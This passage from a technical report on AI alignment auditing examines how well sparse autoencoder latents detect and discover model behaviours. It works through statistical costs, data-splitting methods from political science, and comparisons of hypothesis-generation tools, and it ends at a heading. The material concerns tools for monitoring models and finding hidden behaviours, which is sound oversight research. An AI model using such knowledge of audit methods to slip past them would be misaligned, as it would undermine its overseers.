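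Peng and colleagues then explain why we should expect SAEs to lose when the concept is an input. An SAE computes its reconstruction from the original activation, so the reconstruction cannot give a classifier more information about a concept than the activation does. It usually gives less, because the SAE reconstructs imperfectly.

The information argument is correct, but it doesn't fully explain the results. A probe has to learn from a limited number of examples, and throwing away irrelevant detail can make learning easier. Kantamneni and colleagues hoped to see this benefit when they tested small and noisy datasets. The information argument shows that an SAE probe can't beat the best possible probe on the original activations, but it took experiments to show that SAE probes usually don't beat the probes people can actually train.

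The argument also poses a problem for discovery, since information that the SAE discards is unavailable for that job too. Smith and colleagues measured the loss by training ordinary linear probes on the reconstructions. Compared with probes on the original activations, the AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 when the SAEs were trained further on chat data. An auditor looking for unexpected behaviour has reason to worry more about the loss on unfamiliar prompts.

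The most important point in the reply for audits is that the investigator can annotate the texts for the suggested concept directly and discard the latent. Detection and steering have no later step that replaces the latent, so every error it makes is an error in the result.

Ordinary probes can also reveal something unexpected. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that one of the most informative SAE latents was active mainly on full stops, which ended the AI texts more often than the human ones. When they ran a probe trained to separate the two groups over a large collection of other text, it responded to punctuation too. They concede that a probe gives only one direction, which mixes together all the differences between the groups, whereas an SAE offers many separate candidates. Finding out whether those candidates are better than the ones from rival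 hypothesis generators requires a direct comparison.

### What an unreliable latent costs

How much harm does an unreliable latent do in discovery? Suppose a concept occurs in a share p of a chatbot's replies. A latent is active on a share r of the replies that contain the concept, and on a share f of those that don't. The share of all replies on which it is active is

rp + f(1 − p) = f + (r − f)p

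If an auditor compares two chatbots, the f at the front cancels. A true difference of D in how often the concept occurs therefore appears as a difference of

(r − f)D

in how often the latent is active. Take a poor latent, with r = 0.4 and f = 0.02, and a concept that occurs in 15% of chatbot A's replies and 5% of chatbot B's.

| | Perfect annotation | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 15% | 7.7% |
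| Chatbot B | 5% | 3.9% |
| Difference | 10 points | 3.8 points |
| Replies needed from each chatbot | about 137 | about 590 |

The last row gives the number of replies needed for an 80% chance of finding a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level. If q₁ and q₂ are the two rates in a column, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)²

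So a search using a latent that misses 60% of cases needs a little over four times as many replies. That is a real drawback, but chatbot replies are easy to generate, and the result is still valid evidence of a difference. An auditor who can't name the concept can't stop at 137 replies anyway. Once the latent has led the auditor to the concept, annotating the replies accurately will recover the full ten-point difference.

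An auditor needs more replies to search a whole dictionary while avoiding false alarms. With 65,536 latents, keeping the chance of even one false alarm below 5% would take about 2,500 replies from each chatbot, using the simplest correction for multiple comparisons. An auditor may prefer to let some false alarms through and remove them at the next step.

Although detection and discovery are different jobs, detection tests are relevant to discovery because an auditor needs fewer replies when a latent is a better detector. If we treat a latent as either on or off, its AUC is (1 + r − f)/2. For the latent in the example, this is 0.69, almost exactly the AxBench average for latents chosen by label. For latents chosen using the training texts, the average AUC was 0.917, which corresponds to r − f = 0.83. With f still at 0.02, the auditor would need only about 205 replies. This conversion is rough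 because AxBench also used activation strength.

The higher AUC is probably the better guide to whether a difference will show up. An auditor who ranks all the latents by how much they differ between two chatbots will tend to find the most responsive one, whatever its label. The label matters afterwards, when the auditor has to interpret the difference. AxBench may overstate SAEs' performance here, though, because all of its concepts came from SAE labels.

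Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimated something close to r. They showed a language model passages on which a latent was active, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured the fraction of new passages that activated the latent. The mean fraction was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million, so the larger dictionaries had less reliable latents on average.

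By this measure, r = 0.4 is pessimistic for a typical latent, but some latents are that bad even with high label scores. Among 1,347 latents with high label scores in one SAE, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged the passages that failed to activate a latent to be nearly as close a match as real examples, so bad writing by the language model doesn't explain the failures.

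The averages are probably too favourable for an audit. Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often stopped responding when the passage was shortened, which removed between 51% and 79% of latents in these SAEs. Their new passages also resembled ones that had already activated the latent, whereas an auditor's concept may be broader. For example, the "living room" latent might respond very reliably to new English passages about living rooms and still miss every French one.

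### When a latent hides the difference

If r equals f, the latent is equally active on replies with and without the concept, and collecting more replies will not help. Rare behaviours come close to this in practice because false alarms outnumber the real cases. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1% of chatbot A's replies and never in chatbot B's. The same poor latent is active on 2.38% of A's replies and 2% of B's, so the auditor needs about 23,000 replies from each chatbot. With perfect annotation, the auditor would need roughly 800 from each.

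The calculation also assumes that the latent is equally reliable on both chatbots. If it isn't, the measurements can hide a large difference. If the true rates are still 15% and 5% and f is still 0.02, but the latent catches only 20% of the cases in chatbot A's replies and 60% in chatbot B's, it will be active on 4.7% of A's replies and 4.9% of B's. More data would only make the auditor more confident that the chatbots hardly differ. The latent could be less reliable on chatbot A if A often answered in French and the latent responded mainly to English.

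Another possible cause is feature absorption, in which a general latent stops responding to inputs that a more specific latent covers. A "maths" latent might be inactive on algebra because the SAE has a separate "algebra" latent. A chatbot that talked mostly about algebra could then seem to rarely discuss maths. The damage may be limited, since the auditor might still notice the algebra latent.

A wrong label can hide a concept even when the latent detects it accurately. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label described the names of researchers and scientific authors. If this latent were much more active for one chatbot than another, an auditor who trusted the label would annotate the replies for researchers' names and find no difference. The auditor would correctly reject that hypothesis but miss the difference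 in references to Italian places. The auditor could catch the error by rereading the texts that activated the latent before discarding it.

The SAE may also have no latent for the concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes an artificial test in which three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, so this is a serious possibility.

Discovery with an imprecise latent therefore takes more work but is still valid, as long as the latent responds more to the concept than to its absence and does so about equally in the groups being compared. Peng and colleagues' reply holds under those conditions. If either condition fails, an auditor may never reach the annotation step that is supposed to catch the error.

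### Whether known concepts matter more

Some researchers would accept all this and still think that discovery is the less important job for safety. Developers already know many of the things they need to detect and stop in live conversations, such as help with weapons or deception of users. A detector with r = 0.4 would miss 60% of the cases, and nobody would annotate the missed conversations afterwards. Smith and colleagues suggest that linear probes, which take little compute, could already do useful monitoring of this kind.

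Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in an online discussion of the DeepMind results that perhaps only 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems that nobody anticipated. Marks thought more of it comes from overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolate the part that matters. For example, a model's answers might reflect its own beliefs or its predictions of what people believe. It may be hard to collect examples that separate the two when people's beliefs are usually correct.

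This case doesn't fit neatly into Peng and colleagues' division, because the concept is known but the baselines that beat SAEs in the tests relied on labelled examples or on a language model reading the text. Marks points to an experiment on a classifier that predicted people's occupations from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. Researchers removed the latents they judged to be about gender, without needing data that separated gender from occupation. A simpler method, deleting gendered words, was later found to work well on the same task, and Marks accepts that this weakens the evidence. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

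The 35% is one person's rough guess about a whole field, and it is more useful for deciding what research to fund than how to judge a tool in an audit. Alignment audits look for hidden behaviours, so discovery should count for more there than in interpretability generally. But much of an audit is still checking for known faults, and an auditor who can describe a fault and get examples of it has little reason to start with an SAE. The case for using an SAE is stronger when the auditor can't get examples, and stronger still when the auditor doesn't yet know what fault to look for.

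## Splitting the data before looking at it

An auditor who doesn't know what fault to look for has to search, and a wide enough search nearly always finds something. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using the standard methods of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. An MRI scan has thousands of data points, so some will fit almost any pattern by chance, as will some latents in an SAE with 65,536 of them.

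Political scientists ran into this problem when they began using topic models in experiments. In a paper circulated in 2018 and published in *Science Advances* in 2022, Egami and colleagues recommend dividing the texts at random before anyone reads them, then finding the categories in one part and estimating effects in the other. They wanted to know whether a treatment changes what people write, which is much like asking whether a new version of a chatbot writes differently from the old one.

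### The codebook function

The argument starts from the codebook function g, the rule for coding each text. Suppose we want to know whether voters prefer candidates who are lawyers. One g returns 1 if a candidate's biography contains the word "lawyer" and 0 otherwise. A second g also returns 1 for "attorney", "JD" or "law school". For a third, a research assistant reads each biography and decides whether the candidate is a lawyer. All three are meant to measure the same concept, but they will code some biographies differently.

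A g that works on one collection of texts often doesn't work on another, even though the concept carries over. To detect right-wing populism in American editorials, researchers might look for affection for Donald Trump, but in British editorials distaste for the European Union would be a better sign. A score of 0.9 then means something different in each country. An auditor who chooses a latent's cut-off using chat replies will have the same problem when applying it to transcripts of coding work.

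If researchers fix g before the experiment, the rest is ordinary statistics. Write Y(1) for what a person would write after receiving the treatment and Y(0) for what the same person would write without it. The average treatment effect is the average, over everyone, of

g(Y(1)) − g(Y(0))

Nobody can observe both texts for the same person, but with random assignment the difference between the two groups' averages is a good estimate. However, researchers rarely know g in advance. They usually develop it by reading some of the texts, training a classifier or fitting a topic model.

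### Four people and six random assignments

Egami and colleagues use an imaginary experiment on four people to show what can go wrong. Persons 1 and 2 write about candidates' morals if treated and about taxes if not. Persons 3 and 4 write about polarisation if treated and about immigration if not. The experimenter treats two people chosen at random, then creates a category for every topic that comes up.

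| People treated | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | morals | morals | immigration | immigration | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | morals | taxes | polarisation | immigration | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | morals | taxes | immigration | polarisation | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | taxes | morals | polarisation | immigration | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | taxes | morals | immigration | polarisation | 4 |
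| 3 and 4 | taxes | taxes | polarisation | polarisation | 2 |

Experimenters normally assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on who else received the treatment. The four people satisfy this assumption because each person's reply depends only on their own treatment. The analyst breaks it by building the codebook from everyone's replies. Person 4 writes about immigration in the first two rows, but the analyst codes that reply with two categories in one row and four in the other. Egami and colleagues called this an analyst-induced violation of the assumption in 2018 and renamed it the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference with Latent Variables in the 2022 version.

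The dependence makes it hard even to judge whether an estimate is good. An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible assignments equals the true value. The treatment makes two of the four people write about morals, so the true effect on that category is 0.5. If the experimenter had fixed the four categories beforehand, the estimates in the six rows would be 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.5. With a codebook built from the replies, the last row has no estimate because nobody mentioned morals, so the category doesn't exist. The other five estimates average 0.6, but it isn't clear that this is the right average.

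The other problem is overfitting, which means finding an effect that exists in the sample but not in the population. It can happen even if every assignment gives the same categories. Researchers try several versions of g and keep the one that seems clearest or most interesting, which may be the one with the largest accidental difference between the groups. Text makes this easy because it allows so many versions, and because people readily explain even random patterns once they have seen them. Egami and colleagues therefore warn that validating the categories may not be enough, since a coherent, well-labelled topic can still differ between two groups only by luck.

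They also consider two alternatives to splitting the data. Researchers could write the codebook before seeing any texts, but would then miss important things that people say. Or they could assume that g would have been the same under any assignment, which would remove the dependence but not the overfitting.

### The procedure

Egami and colleagues prefer a five-step procedure. Their "training set" and "test set" are the discovery set and confirmation set in this report.

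1. Divide the texts at random into a discovery set and a confirmation set, half and half by default. Do this before anything else, even cleaning the text. A third party, such as a survey firm, can hold the confirmation set.
2. Search the discovery set for a g that is interpretable, theoretically interesting, faithful to its labels and practical to apply.
3. Validate g by reading texts in the discovery set, and revise it as often as necessary. Then fix the labels, example documents and planned tests, including any correction for running several tests.
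4. Apply g to the confirmation set and estimate the effects.
5. Check that g fits the confirmation set nearly as well as it fitted the discovery set and that the labels still describe the texts. Make no changes, whatever the answer.

The most important rule is to use the confirmation set only once. A researcher who revises g after seeing those texts brings both problems back. As long as g stays fixed, the error rate of the final test doesn't depend on how many versions the researcher tried during discovery.

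The confirmation set should represent the population the claim is about, but the discovery set can include other texts if they are similar enough to suggest a useful g. An auditor could add old transcripts, incident reports or another model's replies to the discovery set.

### The immigration experiments

The first application shows how burdensome the once-only rule can be. It started from a telephone survey of 1,300 people in 2000. Respondents heard about a 28-year-old foreign man convicted of entering the United States illegally. In one version he had never been in prison, while in the other he had served two prison sentences, one for a violent crime, and had been deported before. Egami and colleagues wanted to know how this history affected people's reasons for the punishment they favoured, but the interviewers had asked "Why?" only when a respondent opposed prison.

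In the summer of 2017 the researchers ran a new version with 1,299 people on Mechanical Turk and asked everyone for at least two sentences of explanation. They fitted a topic model to half of the answers and labelled its topics using three categories chosen beforehand: prison, deport and allow to stay. When they applied the model to the other half, they realised that some labels were inaccurate and that they needed more categories.

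The researchers could easily have corrected the labels, but that would have meant changing g after looking at the confirmation set. Instead, they recruited 1,094 new people that September, excluding anyone who had taken part in the summer. This time, two of the researchers labelled the topics independently, using only the discovery half, and agreed on final labels before opening the other half.

The new model had 11 topics. People who read about the criminal history wrote more about maximum punishment, deportation and sending the man back. Those who did not were more likely to say that he should be allowed to stay or that it depended on the circumstances. The 2018 version of the paper also reports the second experiment, which had similar results. The extra experiment therefore improved the labels without changing the main conclusion, though the researchers could not have known this beforehand.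 The 2022 version omits the second experiment's results because of the poor labels but releases the data, so readers can check that the team did not leave out a conflicting result.

### The consumer complaints

In the other application, the text is the treatment. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to financial companies and records whether they respond in time. Egami and colleagues downloaded 113,424 complaints and looked for features that made a timely response more likely. They put only 10% in the discovery set, because about 11,000 complaints were plenty for finding features, and kept the other 90% to estimate the effects precisely.

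Their algorithm looks for yes-or-no features that help predict both the wording of a complaint and the response. In the 2022 version, it found five features: complaints about mortgages, credit scores and credit cards were more likely to get a timely response, while those that narrated events or gave detailed documentation were less likely to. In the 2018 version, Egami and colleagues used the same number of complaints and the same 10/90 split but found eight features, and detailed complaints were more likely to get a timely response. The two "detailed" features share several keywords, including "letter", "request" and "time".

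The reversal may come from the other features. The regression estimates each feature's effect with the others held constant, so changing them can change the estimate and even its sign. A split can't prevent this, because it tests a given g and two different g's can both pass. The later analysis wasn't strictly a first look at the data either. If both versions put 90% of the same complaints in the confirmation set, at least eight-ninths of the later set must have been in the earlier one.

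The split also doesn't show what caused the response. Fong and Grimmer found that estimating the effect of a feature discovered in text requires assuming that the unmeasured features either are unrelated to the measured ones or have no effect on the outcome. Observational research relies on similar assumptions to rule out omitted-variable bias. Suppose that people write more detailed complaints when a dispute is complicated, and that complicated disputes take longer to answer. Researchers could then confirm in new complaints, however many they check, that detailed ones get slower responses, and still be wrong to conclude that the detail caused the delay.

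### Letting a language model propose the differences

Splitting also reduces statistical power. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect with all its data, it has about a 50% chance with half. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* treats this as the main drawback, and adds that researchers have to choose the size of the confirmation set before they know what they will be measuring. One remedy is to make discovery more efficient. *Identifying sparse treatment effects in high-dimensional outcome spaces* (2024) presents a method that, in small samples, selects promising outcomes better than ranking them one by one, which could leave more data for estimating the effect.

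Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, keep the split but have a language model do the searching. They begin by testing whether two groups of texts differ at all. The model reads the discovery texts with their group labels, then guesses the group of each confirmation text. If the groups don't differ, its guesses should match the true labels no better than they match shuffled ones. The researchers shuffle the labels many times and calculate

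p = (1 + number of shuffles on which the guesses do at least as well) / (1 + number of shuffles)

This p-value is valid however the model makes its guesses, provided that it has never seen the true labels.

They tried the method on 200 abstracts of econometrics papers, which one team member had sorted by whether they matched that person's research interests. On the 100 abstracts in the confirmation half, Gemini 1.5 Pro guessed 86% correctly, compared with 71% for always choosing the larger group. None of 10,000 shuffles did as well.

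Gemini then proposed five themes from the discovery half, such as an emphasis on causal effects, each with a scale from 0 to 3. Another member of the team scored the confirmation half. Modarressi and colleagues report clear differences on four of the five themes. That seems generous, because by their standard errors only the causal effects theme would pass if they divided the usual 5% threshold among the five tests.

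They insist on human scoring because splitting the data can't reveal a wrong label. Suppose the model proposes "talks about cars" and then counts boats as cars. The difference may well appear again in the confirmation set, but it could be a difference in boats. In their own test, the human scorer and Gemini disagreed about which group of abstracts focused more on microeconomics.

Their last step estimates how much of the difference between the groups the themes explain:

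completeness = (accuracy from themes − accuracy from always guessing the larger group) / (accuracy from full text − accuracy from always guessing the larger group)

With human scores, the themes alone identified the group 85% of the time, so completeness was 14/15, or 93%. Completeness was 67% with Gemini's scores and 13% with a supervised topic model.

Auditors could use this measure to look for omissions. If a classifier can tell two chatbots' replies apart far better from the full text than from the confirmed hypotheses, there is more to find. High completeness is weaker evidence that nothing was missed, because a behaviour that appears in one reply in 5,000 has almost no effect on accuracy.

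### Testing every latent at once

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) avoids splitting the data for the main test. It uses an SAE already trained on other text and records whether each latent is active anywhere in each document. Because this g is independent of the experiment, the categories would be the same under any random assignment, which removes the dependence problem. Running thousands of tests still risks false hits.

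In Carlson's example, the treatment affects 100 of 10,000 concepts. Tests at the 5% level might find all 100, but they would also flag about 495 of the 9,900 unaffected concepts. About 83% of the 595 hits would be false.

The traditional correction limits the chance of even one false hit, which makes real effects hard to detect. Carlson instead limits the chance of k or more false hits, where k is a small number chosen beforehand. The method uses resampling to account for latents that tend to be active together. An extension makes it unlikely that the share of false hits exceeds a chosen limit. Carlson proves that the approach works in large samples even when there are far more latents than texts, as long as k stays small. Researchers can check whether k is small enough by randomly assigning people to imaginary treatment groups and counting the hits, all of which must be false.

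The method uses the full sample and leaves the researcher few choices, so there is less room to favour an expected result or overlook a surprising one. Its weakness for auditing is that the hits concern latents. A language model labels the latents afterwards, and Carlson checks the labels on held-out texts, so some splitting is still necessary. Even then, the estimated effect is on the latent, and may differ from the effect on the concept in its label.

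Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false hits among all hits. The method gives every latent a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own with the outcome. A regression then includes both. If β(j) is the coefficient of latent j and β̃(j) that of its knockoff, the latent's score is

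W(j) = |β(j)| − |β̃(j)|

A latent with no real connection to the outcome is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are due to luck. The method selects the latents that score at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t)

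is no higher than the target rate.

Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using an SAE for one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. With a target of 10%, the method selected 129 of 512 latents as connected with whether a review was positive. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but a latent can miss the threshold and still have a connection. For example, if two latents carry the same information, the method may divide the credit between them, leaving both below the threshold.

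The method is also poorly suited to finding rare faults. It needs more texts than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents and discarded those that respond to unusual behaviour. The knockoffs also assume that activations roughly follow a bell curve, but an SAE latent is typically zero on most inputs.

### How many replies an audit needs

If two chatbots are identical, an auditor who tests 65,536 latents at the 5% level will get about 3,277 false hits. The auditor then picks the 20 most striking and corrects for running 20 tests by requiring each to pass at 0.05/20 = 0.0025. If the auditor tests them on the same replies, all 20 will almost certainly pass, since about 164 of the original latents would reach that threshold by chance. On fresh replies, the chance that even one of the 20 passes is at most 5%.

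We can also compare the approaches when there is a real difference. In the earlier example, a behaviour occurs in 15% of one chatbot's replies and 5% of the other's, and a latent misses 60% of cases. Each approach below has about an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

| Approach | Replies needed from each chatbot |
|---|---|
| Test all latents, with at most a 5% chance of any false hit | about 2,500 |
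| Test all latents, with at most a 5% chance of ten or more false hits | about 2,100 |
| Rank the latents, then confirm 20 written definitions on fresh replies | about 1,500 + 500 |

In the last row, the search succeeds if the latent ranks among the top 20, which has about an 80% chance with 1,500 replies. The auditor then writes a definition and annotates 500 fresh replies from each chatbot, which gives a 99% chance of passing at 0.0025. The first two rows use simple corrections, and Carlson's resampling would lower the figures in those rows somewhat if many latents overlap.

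So splitting needn't require more data than testing everything at once. It works well here because the auditor drops the poor latent after the search, as Peng and colleagues recommend, and confirms the hypothesis with accurate annotation. If the annotation were as unreliable as the latent, the confirmation set would need about 2,150 replies instead of 500, and splitting would require the most data of any approach. The comparison also assumes that the auditor works out the right definition from the latent. Otherwise the auditor would confirm nothing by splitting, while testing all the latents would at least show that something differs.

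### Fresh replies and the once-only rule

Auditors can easily generate new replies, so they often don't need to divide a fixed set of data. They can finish the search, work out how many replies the confirmation needs, and then generate them. This solves the political scientists' problem of choosing the size of the confirmation set too early. Auditors do have to make sure that the developer hasn't updated the model in the meantime.

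The new prompts should come from the same source as the old ones. An auditor who has formed a hypothesis about flattery might unintentionally write prompts that invite flattery. Modarressi and colleagues suggest having a third party withhold the confirmation data until the analyst has committed to specific themes. They prefer this to fixing the whole analysis in advance, partly because a language model may propose different themes when rerun. In an audit, the third party could draw the prompts and keep them private until the auditor has filed the definitions.

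The once-only rule is also easier to evade when data is easy to generate, because an auditor whose hypothesis fails can create another confirmation set and try again. In ten independent tests at the 5% level, a false hypothesis has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The auditor should therefore report every attempt or make the threshold stricter.

Some data is still scarce. Nobody can generate more real conversations from last month, and a single run of a long agent task may take hours. In these cases, the auditor has to set some of the data aside before reading any of it.

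### What to hold out

New replies to the same prompts are the easiest data to get, but they guard only against chance variation in the model's replies. A difference that comes from five odd prompts will reappear every time the auditor uses those prompts. To make a claim about a wider range of prompts, the auditor has to hold out some prompts.

Near-duplicates can also undermine the split. Suppose an auditor has 2,000 prompts, 20 variants of each of 100 templates. A random split by prompt will put variants of almost every template in both halves. Even a template with two variants has about a 50% chance of appearing in both. A pattern that depends on a few templates will then show up in the confirmation set as well, and the auditor will mistake it for a general one. It is safer to keep all variants of a template together and put 50 templates in each half. The auditor can group the prompts this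 way without looking at any replies.

Near-duplicates also make the sample look larger than it is. If m is the number of variants per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 variants and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 149 unrelated ones. The figures in the last table are for unrelated prompts. An auditor who wants findings to generalise to new subjects, such as from medical to legal questions, should hold out whole subjects.

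A claim about a training method needs evidence from several training runs. Suppose a developer trains one model with a new method and one with the old, and the auditor confirms on thousands of fresh prompts that the first flatters users more. This is good evidence about those two models but hardly any about the method, because another run with a different random seed might have come out differently.

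Shuffling the labels shows how little two runs can prove. If the method makes no difference, every way of assigning the labels "new" and "old" to the runs is equally likely. One run per method allows only two arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.5. Two runs per method allow six, as in the four-person experiment, and the lowest possible p-value is 1/6. Four runs per method allow 70, and the lowest is about 0.014. These figures are for one-sided tests and exclude any run that suggested the hypothesis.

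Most auditors won't have eight spare training runs of a large model. They could search in older or smaller models and save the full-size runs for confirmation, since the discovery set doesn't have to be representative. If the audit covers only one released model, a single run is enough, but the auditor can't assume the findings apply to the next version.

Holding out texts or runs also can't show that a latent reflects anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. A latent from such a network might respond to the same words in every new batch of texts, so its pattern would hold up on the held-out texts too. The paper recommends testing findings against explicit alternatives. When auditors study a target model's own activations, one such test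 is to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy and see whether the finding disappears.

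## Generating hypotheses and comparing the tools that do it

Holding data out protects an auditor from false hypotheses, but the auditor still needs good hypotheses to test. In *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, the economists Dell and Rambachan (2026) describe four stages that most hypothesis-generating tools share. The tool scores every text, selects texts with high and low scores, has a person or a language model name what separates them, and tests that difference on fresh data. They note that researchers have done little to compare the many ways of carrying out these stages.

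An SAE is used in the first stage, where every latent is a possible score. To judge an SAE as a discovery tool, we have to compare the final hypotheses it leads to with those from other tools.

### The HypotheSAEs procedure

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a tool that looks for features of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether a headline gets clicks. An auditor could use "written by the new version of the chatbot" as the outcome.

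The tool works on text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (1,536 here) that a neural network assigns to a whole text, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The tool has four steps.

1. Train a small SAE, with roughly a thousand latents, on the embeddings of the texts under study.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that forces most coefficients to exactly zero. Adjust the penalty until the number of latents left equals the number of hypotheses wanted, such as 20.
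3. For each of these latents, show a language model ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask which concept distinguishes them. Do this three times and keep the label that best separates 200 sample texts.
4. Have a language model annotate held-out texts for each labelled concept, and test whether the annotations predict the outcome.

The last step doesn't use the latent, as Peng and colleagues recommend. The search also takes little compute, because the language model doesn't have to read every text.

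Movva and colleagues prove a result about how much an imperfect label can cost. Suppose the outcome lies between 0 and 1. A latent's separation score, S(latent), is the gap between the average outcome when it is active and the average when it is not. S(label) is the same gap for texts with and without the labelled concept. Then

S(label) ≥ S(latent) − δ

where δ is 1 minus the lower of the label's precision and recall, divided by a number close to 1 when the concept and the latent are both rare.

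This guarantee is weak at realistic values. In the headline data, 14 of the 15 significant hypotheses had separation scores between 0.09 and 0.16. For a latent with a score of 0.15 that is active on 5% of texts, precision and recall must both exceed about 86% before the formula guarantees any difference. The result explains why good labels matter, but the test on held-out texts is still needed.

### Known topics and real outcomes

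Movva and colleagues tested whether the tool recovers known answers, using Wikipedia articles and congressional bills that people had already sorted into narrow topics. The outcome was 1 if a text belonged to any of the five most frequent topics, so a perfect tool would name those five. A harder version used 15 Wikipedia topics.

"Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation" compares HypotheSAEs with three other tools. BERTopic is a topic model that clusters embeddings. NLParam trains a network to predict the outcome and has a language model label its neurons. HypoGeniC shows a language model some examples with their outcomes, asks for hypotheses, and asks again about the examples those hypotheses get wrong.

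The middle columns of the table give F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for how well the hypotheses picked out the texts in each topic.

| Tool | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Bills, 5 topics | Significant on real data | Cost on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 45 of 60 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 23 of 60 | $0.19 |
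| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 24 of 60 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 20 of 60 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs named two of the five Wikipedia topics exactly. Its other three hypotheses were too narrow or too broad, such as New York State highways for a topic that covered roads throughout the Northeast. BERTopic scored slightly lower on the bills, but its hypotheses there matched the wording of the true topics better. All the topics were common ones, so an auditor can learn little from these scores about rare behaviours.

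The real datasets were restaurant reviews, congressional speeches and pairs of headlines. Each tool proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and the researchers counted those that remained significant on held-out texts in a regression containing all 20. This penalises repetition, but near-duplicates can still both count. The headline count, for example, includes both "being surprised, shocked, or unprepared" and "a surprising or unexpected action or outcome".

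HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs did. But one of HypoGeniC's best hypotheses was that unhappy reviewers express disappointment with the overall experience, which adds little to knowing that the review is bad. The hypotheses HypotheSAEs produced about food poisoning, aggressive staff and dishonest business practices are more useful to a restaurant owner.

The researchers also checked whether the findings added anything to earlier work. A classic study had listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. Out of 100 hypotheses about the same speeches, 33 were significant, and 28 of those remained significant after controlling for the phrases.

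The comparison partly reflects cost. Because NLParam and HypoGeniC have a language model annotate every training text, the researchers limited both to 20,000 texts, while HypotheSAEs searched 114,000 speeches. The limit was reasonable, since it still allowed NLParam and HypoGeniC up to 50 times HypotheSAEs' budget. But an auditor of a frontier model can easily afford $70 and would care more about which tool does best without the limit.

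Dell and Rambachan independently applied the procedure to 2,951 survey answers about the causes of inflation, which other economists had coded by hand into 479 features. Twenty latents recovered 77% of the hand-coding's predictive signal, but replacing the latents with written concepts reduced this to 51%. Some of the concepts, such as blaming President Biden by nickname, had no close counterpart in the hand-coding.

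### Comparing what chatbots write

Jiang and colleagues use a pretrained SAE and look for latents that are active more often in one collection of texts than in another. Using a pretrained SAE saves work but limits the search. Carlson observes that with such SAEs, hypothesis generation has in a sense already happened during training.

Some concepts may be missing on purpose. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents came with labels, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because the company that trained the SAE removed many harmful features. Removing them could be a sensible precaution for a public release, but they are the features a safety auditor would most want to keep.

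They first tested the method on known differences, using film descriptions from different genres and replies that one model had written in different tones. A language model compared each of the five top latents with the true difference, scoring it 1 if it was the same, 0.5 if related and 0 if unrelated. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. The half marks make these averages hard to interpret, since 0.75 could mean that every latent was at least related or that a quarter were unrelated. One latent that came up for an "organized" tone was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content", which an auditor might not have understood without already knowing the true difference.

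For comparisons between chatbots, they relabelled the top 200 latents and had a language model summarise them in at most ten hypotheses. In their two baselines, which used no SAE, a language model listed the differences between pairs of replies to the same prompt, then either summarised or clustered them. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described bigger differences in frequency, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much. Besides tending to clarify ambiguities, Grok-4 invited further interaction more often than the other models, by 46 percentage points.

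The savings grow with the number of models because the auditor computes each reply's latents once and can reuse them, while the baselines must process the replies again for every comparison.

SAEs did especially well at finding odd combinations. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with unusual pairings, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They recovered the pairings by searching for latents that were often active together but had dissimilar labels. A language model reading the same texts found or missed the pairings depending on the order of the texts.

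The researchers used the same search on the training data of Tulu-3, an open model, and found that answers to maths problems often included "I hope it is correct", which the language-model baseline had missed. They then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase and also used it on some coding questions, particularly those with several parts and a named character. This is close to what an auditor needs, because the researchers used the SAE to form a hypothesis about a habit nobody had asked about, then tested it without relying on the SAE.

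### A stronger language-model baseline

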